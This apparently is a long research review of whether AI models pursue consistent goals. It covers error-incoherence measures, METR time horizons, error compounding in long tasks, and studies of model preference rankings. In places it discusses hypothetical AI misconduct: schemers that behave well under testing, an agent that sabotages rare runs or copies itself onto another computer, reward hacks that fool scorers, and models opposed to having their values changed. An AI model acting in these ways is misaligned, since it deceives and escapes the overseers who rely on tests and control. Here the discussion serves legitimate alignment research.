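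Averaging doesn't work as well for agents, because an agent can't average two bank transfers or undo a sent email. Hägele and colleagues give this as one reason to expect inconsistent failures in the real world, where small random differences build up over a run unless something corrects them. Other ways of correcting errors might still work. For example, an agent can write several versions of a program in separate copies of the software, run the tests, and keep the best one. A company could therefore make an agent far more consistent by changing its scaffold, so inconsistency in a bare model is a poor guide to how consistent the finished product will be. It is an even poorer guide to the model's aims, which averaging doesn't change.

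### The word "incoherence"

The first version of the paper called its measure "incoherence". RobertM thought this led readers to confuse a technical quantity with the ordinary meaning of the word. The paper's introduction contrasted consistent pursuit of the wrong objective with "hot mess" failures, and the blog post imagined an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. But the measure is a share of error, which doesn't show whether a model got distracted. For example, a programmer learning a new language who makes different slips each day has high error-incoherence but a clear goal.

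One of the researchers largely conceded this point, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which the team had put together much more hastily than the paper. The revised paper and post use "error-incoherence", and the post now describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures.

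RobertM gave the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its error is variance, but RobertM saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't coherently pursue goals contrary to people's interests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be "a much better position to be in", because any goal the model pursued without being trained to would be inconsistent across copies and over time.

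That reply assumes that if an agent's results vary, its goals vary too, which need not be true. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 999 of every 1,000 runs and sabotages it in the other one, always for the same purpose. Its pass rate is 99.9%, so its error-incoherence is also 99.9%. The measure would therefore classify nearly all of the error from this sabotage as incoherent, despite its consistent purpose.

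Another commenter objected that good strategies sometimes require randomness. A rock-paper-scissors player who always plays rock will lose to anyone who notices, and a novelist would have little use for a model that always offered the same plot. The objection is correct, but it does little to weaken the published results, because a model gains nothing by choosing at random between right and wrong answers to a science question. It matters more to anyone applying the measure to negotiation, security or war, where unpredictable behaviour can be a sign of skill.

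### Learning the target before the skill

David Johnston defended the study in the discussion below the critique. Many pessimists believe that a system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, so that in new situations it will keep its skills but not the goal its developers intended. Johnston argued that such a system should fail in consistent ways, because it can pursue its own goal competently and its behaviour should vary only if randomness happens to help. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game had instead learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. If alignment generalises as far as capabilities do, a system's errors in new situations should look more like slips.

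In the valley experiment, the models' bias fell faster than their variance. Johnston took this as evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching targets in general, which would make a skilled system with the wrong goal less likely.

RobertM had already objected in a critique that bias can come from a lack of ability. The smallest models got stuck partway down the valley because they couldn't follow the path, and nobody thinks they were optimizing for a different point. If the large bias of small models didn't come from a wrong target, its rapid fall doesn't show that training corrects wrong targets quickly.

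The valley experiment also left out what makes inner alignment hard. Every training example led to the same lowest point, so the models had no wrong target to learn. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors, by contrast, an agent could do perfectly in training while learning the wrong target. A fairer test of Johnston's argument would include a wrong target like this and check whether larger models learned the right one before or after they became skilled. Johnston thought a fair summary would call the evidence "extremely weak" support for the view that advanced systems will more often be confused than deceptive.

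The two sides also disagreed about models that scheme, which behave well when they expect to be tested and pursue another goal later. RobertM complained that the paper in effect assumes such models away. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer consistently achieves an outcome nobody wants, so its failures would count as bias. This is true once the schemer acts on its other goal, but during the tests it gives the answers its examiners want, so there is no error to divide into bias and variance.

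Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends to predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because trends in a model's overall loss have often continued from toy systems up to intelligent ones. That is a good reason to collect such measurements, but a trend can only predict the quantity measured, which here is the share of error that varies between tries.

### Newer models

Several tests from 2026 ran newer models repeatedly on the same tasks. None repeats the full experiment, with many tries at each question and separate changes to model size and task length. But some include enough detail for us to work out error-incoherence.

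*cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks that involve operating an ordinary computer. Astra fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and six tasks never. If anything less than full credit counts as a failure, the total error is 6.4 tasks per round and the variance is 0.32, so error-incoherence is 5%. With a faster method of input and output, Astra fully solved 40 tasks every time, four tasks four times, one task once, and five tasks never, so error-incoherence is about 12%.

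Nearly all of Astra's failures were therefore consistent. This bias isn't necessarily a sign of misalignment, since Astra may lack some skill that those few tasks need, or the automatic checker may reject a reasonable solution. The failures would support the pessimists only if they resembled each other in what they achieved.

We can also apply the measure to the programming tasks on which Vrdoljak and colleagues found Claude Fable 5.1 so erratic. Its error-incoherence there is only about 4% to 7%, because most of its error comes from the 75 tasks that it never fully solved. The exact figure depends on how many tries succeeded on each of the 24 tasks that it solved only sometimes. The range is about the same for Astra and about 7% to 13% for Claude Opus 5.5, which solved the most tasks at least once. These figures are probably too low, because a model that solves a task one time in ten will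 fail all five tries 59% of the time and appear unable to solve it.

So the model that seems most inconsistent to customers can be among the most "coherent" by this measure. Customers care how often a model fails a task it got right yesterday, whereas error-incoherence depends heavily on how many tasks the model has almost no chance of getting right. Anyone reporting on later studies needs to specify which of the two they mean.

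Raw variation between runs has not disappeared. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times on 200 programming tasks, and the score for a task typically differed by 0.06 to 0.11 between two runs, though the average over all 200 tasks barely changed. Opus 5.5 showed the same pattern on the engineering problems in *PLE* (2026), where it worked for about an hour per attempt. Its overall average was stable across three runs, but its results on individual tasks varied widely.

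Part of this variation remains even when the software stops choosing words at random. *WatchPoint* (2026) set two open models to pick the most probable fragment every time, and 11.5% of web development tasks still changed between pass and fail when the model M2.7 repeated them, as did 12.7% for the model GLM-5. Error-incoherence depends on how often a model fails as well as on how often its results flip. If a task has probability *p* of passing, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance, so M2.7's average variance was a little under 0.06. With that variance, its error-incoherence would be about 12% if it failed half of its tasks and 58% if it failed a tenth of them.

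In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran six setups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The runs began to diverge within the first few percent of their text. They calculated that it would take about 9 runs to detect an improvement of two percentage points and about 36 to detect an improvement of one, so an apparent trend in a smaller study could easily be due to chance.

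The best recent evidence on the trend comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which measured how often agents repeat their successes and failures. Agents' outcomes were only modestly consistent. The newest models of early 2026 solved more tasks but were not reliably more consistent across both of the study's benchmarks. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. This supports the optimists' prediction that many errors will keep varying between tries. However, the pessimists' argument is about what a system aims at, and an agent can pursue the same goal in different ways on different tries.

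### Looking for a common aim

Imagine two agents that each fail 10% of their runs on every task. The first makes a different mistake each time, such as misreading a date or forgetting a file. Whenever the second fails, it has abandoned the task to copy itself onto another computer, whether the task was writing software, giving medical advice or booking a flight. Only the second has a common aim across contexts, at least in some of its runs, but both have an error-incoherence of 90%. Someone would have to read the failed runs and compare them across tasks to tell the two agents apart.

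Hägele and colleagues' questions about self-preservation and similar topics come closest to this. When they asked Sonnet 4 one question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every try. A model with a strong and settled wish to stay switched on would probably answer more consistently, unless it was hiding the wish. But Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, and their charts of the multiple-choice results leave out sets of questions that showed no noticeable trend. The example therefore doesn't show that Sonnet 4's answers about its own survival usually varied this much.

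*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests a way to investigate why a run failed. An agent may have lost track of something it read thousands of words earlier, it may never have looked for a fact it needed, or it may have understood the situation and done the harmful thing anyway. Experimenters could replay the run and repeat the important information just before the mistake. If the agent now acts correctly, it had probably lost track of that information, which is a failure of persistence within a task. They could also prompt the agent to ask for more information before acting. The post predicts that these two changes would fix most failures, though it reports no experiment. Experimenters could then compare any remaining failures across tasks for signs of a shared purpose.

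## Does success at longer tasks show that models hold to a goal?

Error-incoherence doesn't show whether an agent lost track of its task or lacked a skill. The length of the tasks that agents finish seems to be a more direct test of persistence, since Soares's argument was about long tasks. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has published these lengths since March 2025. They have grown a great deal, but they don't measure how long an agent works.

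### How METR computes a time horizon

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and an automatic way to score the result. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

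Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The number *α* is larger for more capable agents, and *β* sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is two hours and each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. It will then succeed on 33% of four-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

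METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one attempt that a person would build up by trial and error. A task that takes a person ten hours therefore needn't give an agent ten times as many chances to lose track of its goal as a one-hour task. Some of the growth in horizons may come from agents needing fewer steps rather than holding to a goal over more of them.

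Still, METR avoids tasks that are long only because they contain many separate pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. This is close to the work Soares had in mind, and an agent that forgot what it was fixing would do it badly.

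METR also looks for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task, and people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. An agent that worked persistently to fool the scorer can therefore count as a failure, even though it kept to one goal throughout. So the time horizon measures success at the intended task, and it measures persistence only indirectly.

### From four minutes to a working week

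METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
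| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. The pace has since picked up, to a doubling every 131 days counting from 2023 and every 89 days counting from 2024.

These figures depend on which tasks METR uses. For the January release, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised or removed some of the existing ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

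Newer models soon became too capable for this suite to measure reliably. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By March, she admitted that this guess already looked much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. The range was so wide because the model could do nearly everything in the suite, which left few tasks that could show its limit. In May, METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

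METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It reported on a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week of forty hours is nearly 700 times GPT-4's horizon. That ratio is rough because the tasks changed, but no plausible error in it would mean the horizon hadn't grown.

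### Are the failures random?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results in 2025. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task (in human time), its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive element:

chance of success = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

where *h* is the 50% horizon. Ord found that this fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve does. It is the same arithmetic as for a chain of steps that all have to go right. It also implies that reliability is expensive. An agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord noticed that people's success on the same tasks fell more slowly with length, perhaps because they are better at putting earlier mistakes right.

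METR repeatedly ran an agent using GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These results don't fit well with the idea that an agent might wander off at any moment and is more likely to have done so the longer it works. At the time of this analysis, before METR enlarged its task suite, it put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

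With that half-life, a constant failure rate would give GPT-5 between a 40% and a 63% chance on each of these tasks. If the chance is *p*, then six independent runs all end the same way with probability

*p*<sup>6</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>6</sup>

which is only 3% to 7% here. METR found such agreement on about two-thirds of the tasks. Six runs can't separate certainty from high reliability, but this doesn't come close to closing the gap.

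*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found the same thing across 26 models. 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human.

So most of these failures depend on the task, and fewer on bad luck during a run. A model that drifted off by chance would fail different tasks from run to run. GPT-5 probably lacked some skill or knowledge it needed for the tasks it always failed. Something in a task might also distract the agent on every run, and METR would have to read the failed runs to rule that out. On the tasks with mixed results, the agent may sometimes have failed because it lost track of its goal, but an unlucky first guess about where a bug is may also explain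 some failures.

Ord's formula can still describe the average success rate. If an agent always completes one two-hour task, never completes another and completes a third half the time, its average is 50%, the same as if it had an even chance on each. The half-life then describes the tasks as a group, so we can't read it as the rate at which an agent loses its goal.

### Earlier mistakes

To see how errors build up inside a run, we need a task in which each step is equally hard. Akshit Sinha and colleagues built one in 2025. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model only had to carry out these steps correctly, without any planning or outside knowledge.

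Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when the small ones were almost perfect on a single step. But accuracy on each step also fell as the run went on, which wouldn't happen if the failure rate were constant. The cause could have been the amount of text or the model's own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the record of past turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the model was to make one at the next step, and making the model larger did not fix this.

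These models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones, as if the record showed how error-prone they were. This is roughly the opposite of persistence within a task, since a driver who has taken a wrong turning becomes more careful. We might expect the models' behaviour from pretraining, because a text full of wrong sums usually continues with more wrong sums.

By contrast, the accuracy of models that reason at length before answering barely depended on the mistakes in the record. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, while models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning struggled with a handful. Sinha and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning might have trained the reasoning models to get the task right rather than to continue the text in the most likely way. They noted that the result might also arise because the software removes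 a model's old reasoning between turns, so the model starts each step without it.

The first explanation would support the pessimists, because it would mean that training for success had replaced a habit of imitation with something more like pursuing a goal. Optimists can answer that the experimenters restated the task at every turn and that continuing a sum is a very modest goal. I find the result more informative about the trend than the horizons are, because the task grew longer while the difficulty of each step stayed fixed. But the result is limited to one task with no commercial value.

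### Doubts about the scale

Equal jumps on METR's chart needn't be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used the models' results to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why the same line should hold for tasks longer than those in the old suite, the longest of which took about 30 hours.

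The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people tried and tasks that nobody completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could also affect the doubling time.

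Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score that isn't converted into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, a result that matters more for coherence than the dispute about the curve. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability at software work, with hours as convenient units. Christiano had argued against Soares that the relevant tendency should grow with general competence rather than task length. These data can't separate the two because they rise together.

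Outside software, the time a task takes a person may not be a good guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was a poor predictor of success on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of paid work. If an agent fails short tasks in these fields nearly as often as long ones, losing track of its goal over time can't be the main reason it fails.

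### Work that is hard to check

In the November update, METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to appear.

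A model can stick to the goal of designing a test and still design a bad one, so this weakness isn't evidence that models lose track of their goals. It does suggest that the long time horizons depend a good deal on tasks having clear criteria. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Its task times are also based on how long a newcomer with only the instructions would take, and an employee who knows the project would often be faster.

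AI companies' figures for their own work are much lower than METR's. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI described where its agents remain uneven in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

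In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the companies' figures with METR's scale. METR hadn't measured the same models, so Naam estimated their METR horizons from their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam also put the 80% horizon of the best model in September at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

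Twelve minutes and "a few days" can both be true, because agents sometimes complete much longer tasks than they can complete dependably. But Naam's ratios may exaggerate the gap. Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If no one could complete a fifth of the requests in a company's records, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, and its 80% horizon could be a few minutes long. The METR side of the comparison is also an extrapolation.

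If an agent fails at a constant rate over time and completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, its 80% horizon should be about 35 to 70 minutes, but OpenAI's internal figure is 12. If both figures describe roughly the same agents, those agents fail short tasks surprisingly often, given how well they do on long ones. Unclear requests, missing background and gaps in skill would explain this better than a tendency to drift. The contrast between checking training runs and writing inference code also looks like a difference in skill rather than drift.

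### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects that freelancers have already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design and animation. People judge whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects, half of which had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Many failures were mundane, such as files that wouldn't open, missing parts or childish drawings. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

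The index is a useful check on METR's results because the agent gets a brief and some files but no test to run. It has to decide for itself when a floor plan is finished, or whether an animation matches the client's description. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is hard to explain unless agents have become better at keeping to a standard that nobody has written as a test. They have also become better at drawing, handling video and using design software, and the score doesn't show how much each improvement contributed.

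Astra's result also shows that a time horizon measured on one kind of work transfers poorly to another. Astra can finish week-long software tasks in METR's suite, but it fails nearly four-fifths of these projects, most of which took a person far less than a week.

### Two readings of the growth

Pessimists can fairly say that events have gone as Soares expected. Models now finish week-long debugging jobs that require them to keep returning to their targets. The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested no longer copied their own mistakes, and developers had given those models extra training for success. Anyone who thought in 2023 that language models would always lose track of the task after a few steps was wrong.

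Optimists can accept all of this and argue that the goal comes from outside the model. In METR's suite, written instructions state the goal and clear criteria define success. At OpenAI, people choose the task and judge the result. The scaffold provides the memory. When models have less of this support, as in ill-defined internal jobs, they perform worse. This reading explains why the same models can seem capable on METR's chart but unreliable in an office. It also fits the repeated runs, in which the result depends mostly on the task.

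The Remote Labor Index somewhat weakens the optimists' case, because its agents work without ready-made tests. But the client still sets the brief, and a freelance project doesn't show whether the agent would pursue the same end in the next one. I think models have clearly become more persistent within a task, though by less than the raw growth in time horizons suggests. Both sides expected this, so it should change our view very little on whether these models have aims of their own.

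### Experiments that could separate them

Testers could hold difficulty fixed and vary only the length, as Sinha and colleagues did, but use realistic work. For example, they could have an agent repair ten similar faults in one program, and then a hundred, with each repair affecting the next. If the agent repairs the hundredth fault as well as the tenth, it is keeping to its goal, whatever its general ability.

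Testers could also remove the outside supports one at a time. The same agent could attempt the same job with the tests hidden, with its notes deleted halfway through, or with the original request removed from its context after the first hour. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time with everything in place and 55% without the tests, but only 10% without the request. We would conclude that it can judge its own work but relies on the request to know what the work is for. An agent that continued correctly without the request and its notes might only have inferred the goal from half-finished files, so testers would need to check how much of the goal could be inferred from them.

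A more revealing test would change the goal partway through. A user could ask an agent to make a program faster and, after several hours, tell it to make the program simpler instead, even if that makes it slower. Optimists expect the agent to switch as soon as it reads the new instruction. If agents kept slipping in changes that made the program faster, and did so more as models got better at long tasks, users would no longer control their persistence. That result would support Soares's reading much more than another doubling of the horizon would. Testers would need to repeat the test with many pairs of goals, since an agent might keep speeding up a program merely because most of the code in front of it was written for speed.

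## Do models keep the same preferences and goals across contexts?

If a model carried its own aim from one run to the next, it should favour similar outcomes however a question is worded, and act on that preference in its tasks. Researchers have looked for stable preferences by making models choose between outcomes, and have tested whether agents keep to a goal assigned in a prompt. Consistent results in either test could come from a preference that the model acts on, which would be evidence of a common aim across contexts. But they could also come from a stable way of answering questions or from obedience to the current prompt, which would be little evidence of one.

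### A ranking of 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence for consistent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or some AIs becoming citizens of Japan. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the two options and pooled the answers.

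They then looked for one ranking that would explain all of a model's choices. In their formula, each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a spread *σ<sub>x</sub>*, and

*P*(model chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²) )

where Φ turns a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If *x* has an average one point above *y* and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. A model can therefore fit the formula well without giving the same answer every time.

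The rankings fitted to more capable models were better at predicting choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, were also rarer in these models. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

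No developer would have asked for some of these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though the researchers add that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. Pessimists expect unintended values to become more coherent as models improve, and these results seem to fit that expectation.

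### A car or $3,000

These results depend heavily on pooling the answers from both orders of the options. When the researchers offered GPT-4o a choice between (A) $3,000 and (B) a car, it answered "A". When they swapped the options, it answered "A" again, which now meant the car. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o was indifferent between the car and $3,000, and defaulted to "A" when forced to choose. Pooling counts these answers as a 50–50 split, which gives a sensible ranking, with $10,000 at the top, the car and $3,000 level, and $1,000 at the bottom.

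But a user sees the options in only one order. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4o also valued a holiday about as much as the car or the $3,000, and picked the first option whenever it was indifferent. Two questionnaires that differed only in the order of the options would give these answers:

| Choice | First questionnaire | Second questionnaire | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or $3,000 | Car | $3,000 | 50–50 |
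| $3,000 or holiday | $3,000 | Holiday | 50–50 |
| Holiday or car | Holiday | Car | 50–50 |

In the first questionnaire, the model chooses the car over the $3,000, the $3,000 over the holiday, and the holiday over the car. In the second, it reverses all three choices. Pooling the answers leaves the prizes tied and removes the cycle, so the same model looks incoherent on each questionnaire but coherent on average.

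Pooling seems fair for choices like this one. A diner who can't decide and orders the first dish on the menu isn't confused. Pooling also improved the predictions for a wide range of models. But a 50–50 split can also come from firm preferences that change with the wording. If a model firmly chose the car when a question mentioned commuting and the money when it mentioned savings, pooling would give the same 50–50 split as indifference. Researchers have to look at each wording separately to tell the two cases apart.

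### Neutral answers and circular choices

When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) gave GPT-4o the option of saying that it was indifferent, it valued lives equally across countries. They also gave five leading models survey questions about social values. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

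*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that, across 24 models, between 48.2% and 100% of stated preferences were neutral ("equal" or "depends") when the format allowed it. Forcing a choice can still reveal a real leaning, since people who call themselves undecided often lean one way. But a leaning that disappears when the model may abstain is unlikely to be a goal that the model would pursue without being asked.

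Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices of seven open models. If a model with a single noisy ranking of the usual kind picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Such violations remained when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately.

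Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several rankings, each consistent, and draw on a different one from one answer to the next. A committee of consistent members can similarly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when it votes. Explaining DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the car dilemmas took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's took only one. But OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities had more people also took nearly five. That question has a right answer, so a model's answers may require several rankings because its knowledge is patchy, not because it has several sets of values.

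These results are compatible with the very low rate of circular preferences in *Utility Engineering*. Chawla and colleagues used fairly small models and compared similar items, such as one joke with another. *Utility Engineering* compared very different outcomes, such as an asteroid strike, a kayak and a fall in global poverty, which are much easier to rank.

### Repeating the experiment on newer models

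Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They either asked the question on its own or told the model that it was writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script and had to choose an option for it. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 means an identical order.

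The details changed much more. On average, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. The researchers also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when it was writing the video script, and for none in the other contexts.

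Mazeika and colleagues had found that rankings barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or put long software logs in front of them. Both findings can be right, because a software log gives the model no reason to prefer something else, while a model writing a school essay needs an argument that will suit a teacher. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preference from a change in what the model thinks its user expects. The second explanation would fit their finding that Claude was the most sensitive to context of the five models and the small Llama 8B the least, since a more capable model is probably better at writing for an audience. If that explanation is right, the models are following the prompt in all their answers, including those to questions asked without added context.

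A framing effect also needn't be a contradiction. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt gave a reason to indulge, such as buying a special treat, as when it gave a practical one. Many people would reasonably do the same.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for contradictions that context can't explain. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model should prefer a more attractive version to a given alternative at least as often as it prefers a less attractive one. The researchers compared 100 of these sets with 30 alternatives, asking each question 20 times.

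Across 16 set-ups, models kept all seven versions in order in only 59.5% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1% with reasoning switched on. The models could tell which version was better, because they agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly. Greater size didn't reliably help within the GPT-5.4 family, but reasoning did:

| Model | Ladders in order, without reasoning | Ladders in order, with reasoning |
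|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is strict, because one different answer out of twenty can put a ladder out of order. Curves that never changed direction accounted for about 93% of the variation in the models' choices. Newer models therefore have broadly orderly preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues claimed, but Ajayi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the finer order improves steadily with scale.

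### Acting on a preference

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the way models rank outcomes affects their work. They first fitted rankings for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, the sponsor would fund an outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

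Other models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. Leaving out ties, they preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred work done after a plea to try hard 76.8% of the time, so the models being tested could have done better. Those models ranked the outcomes consistently when asked, but their rankings had no visible effect on their effort.

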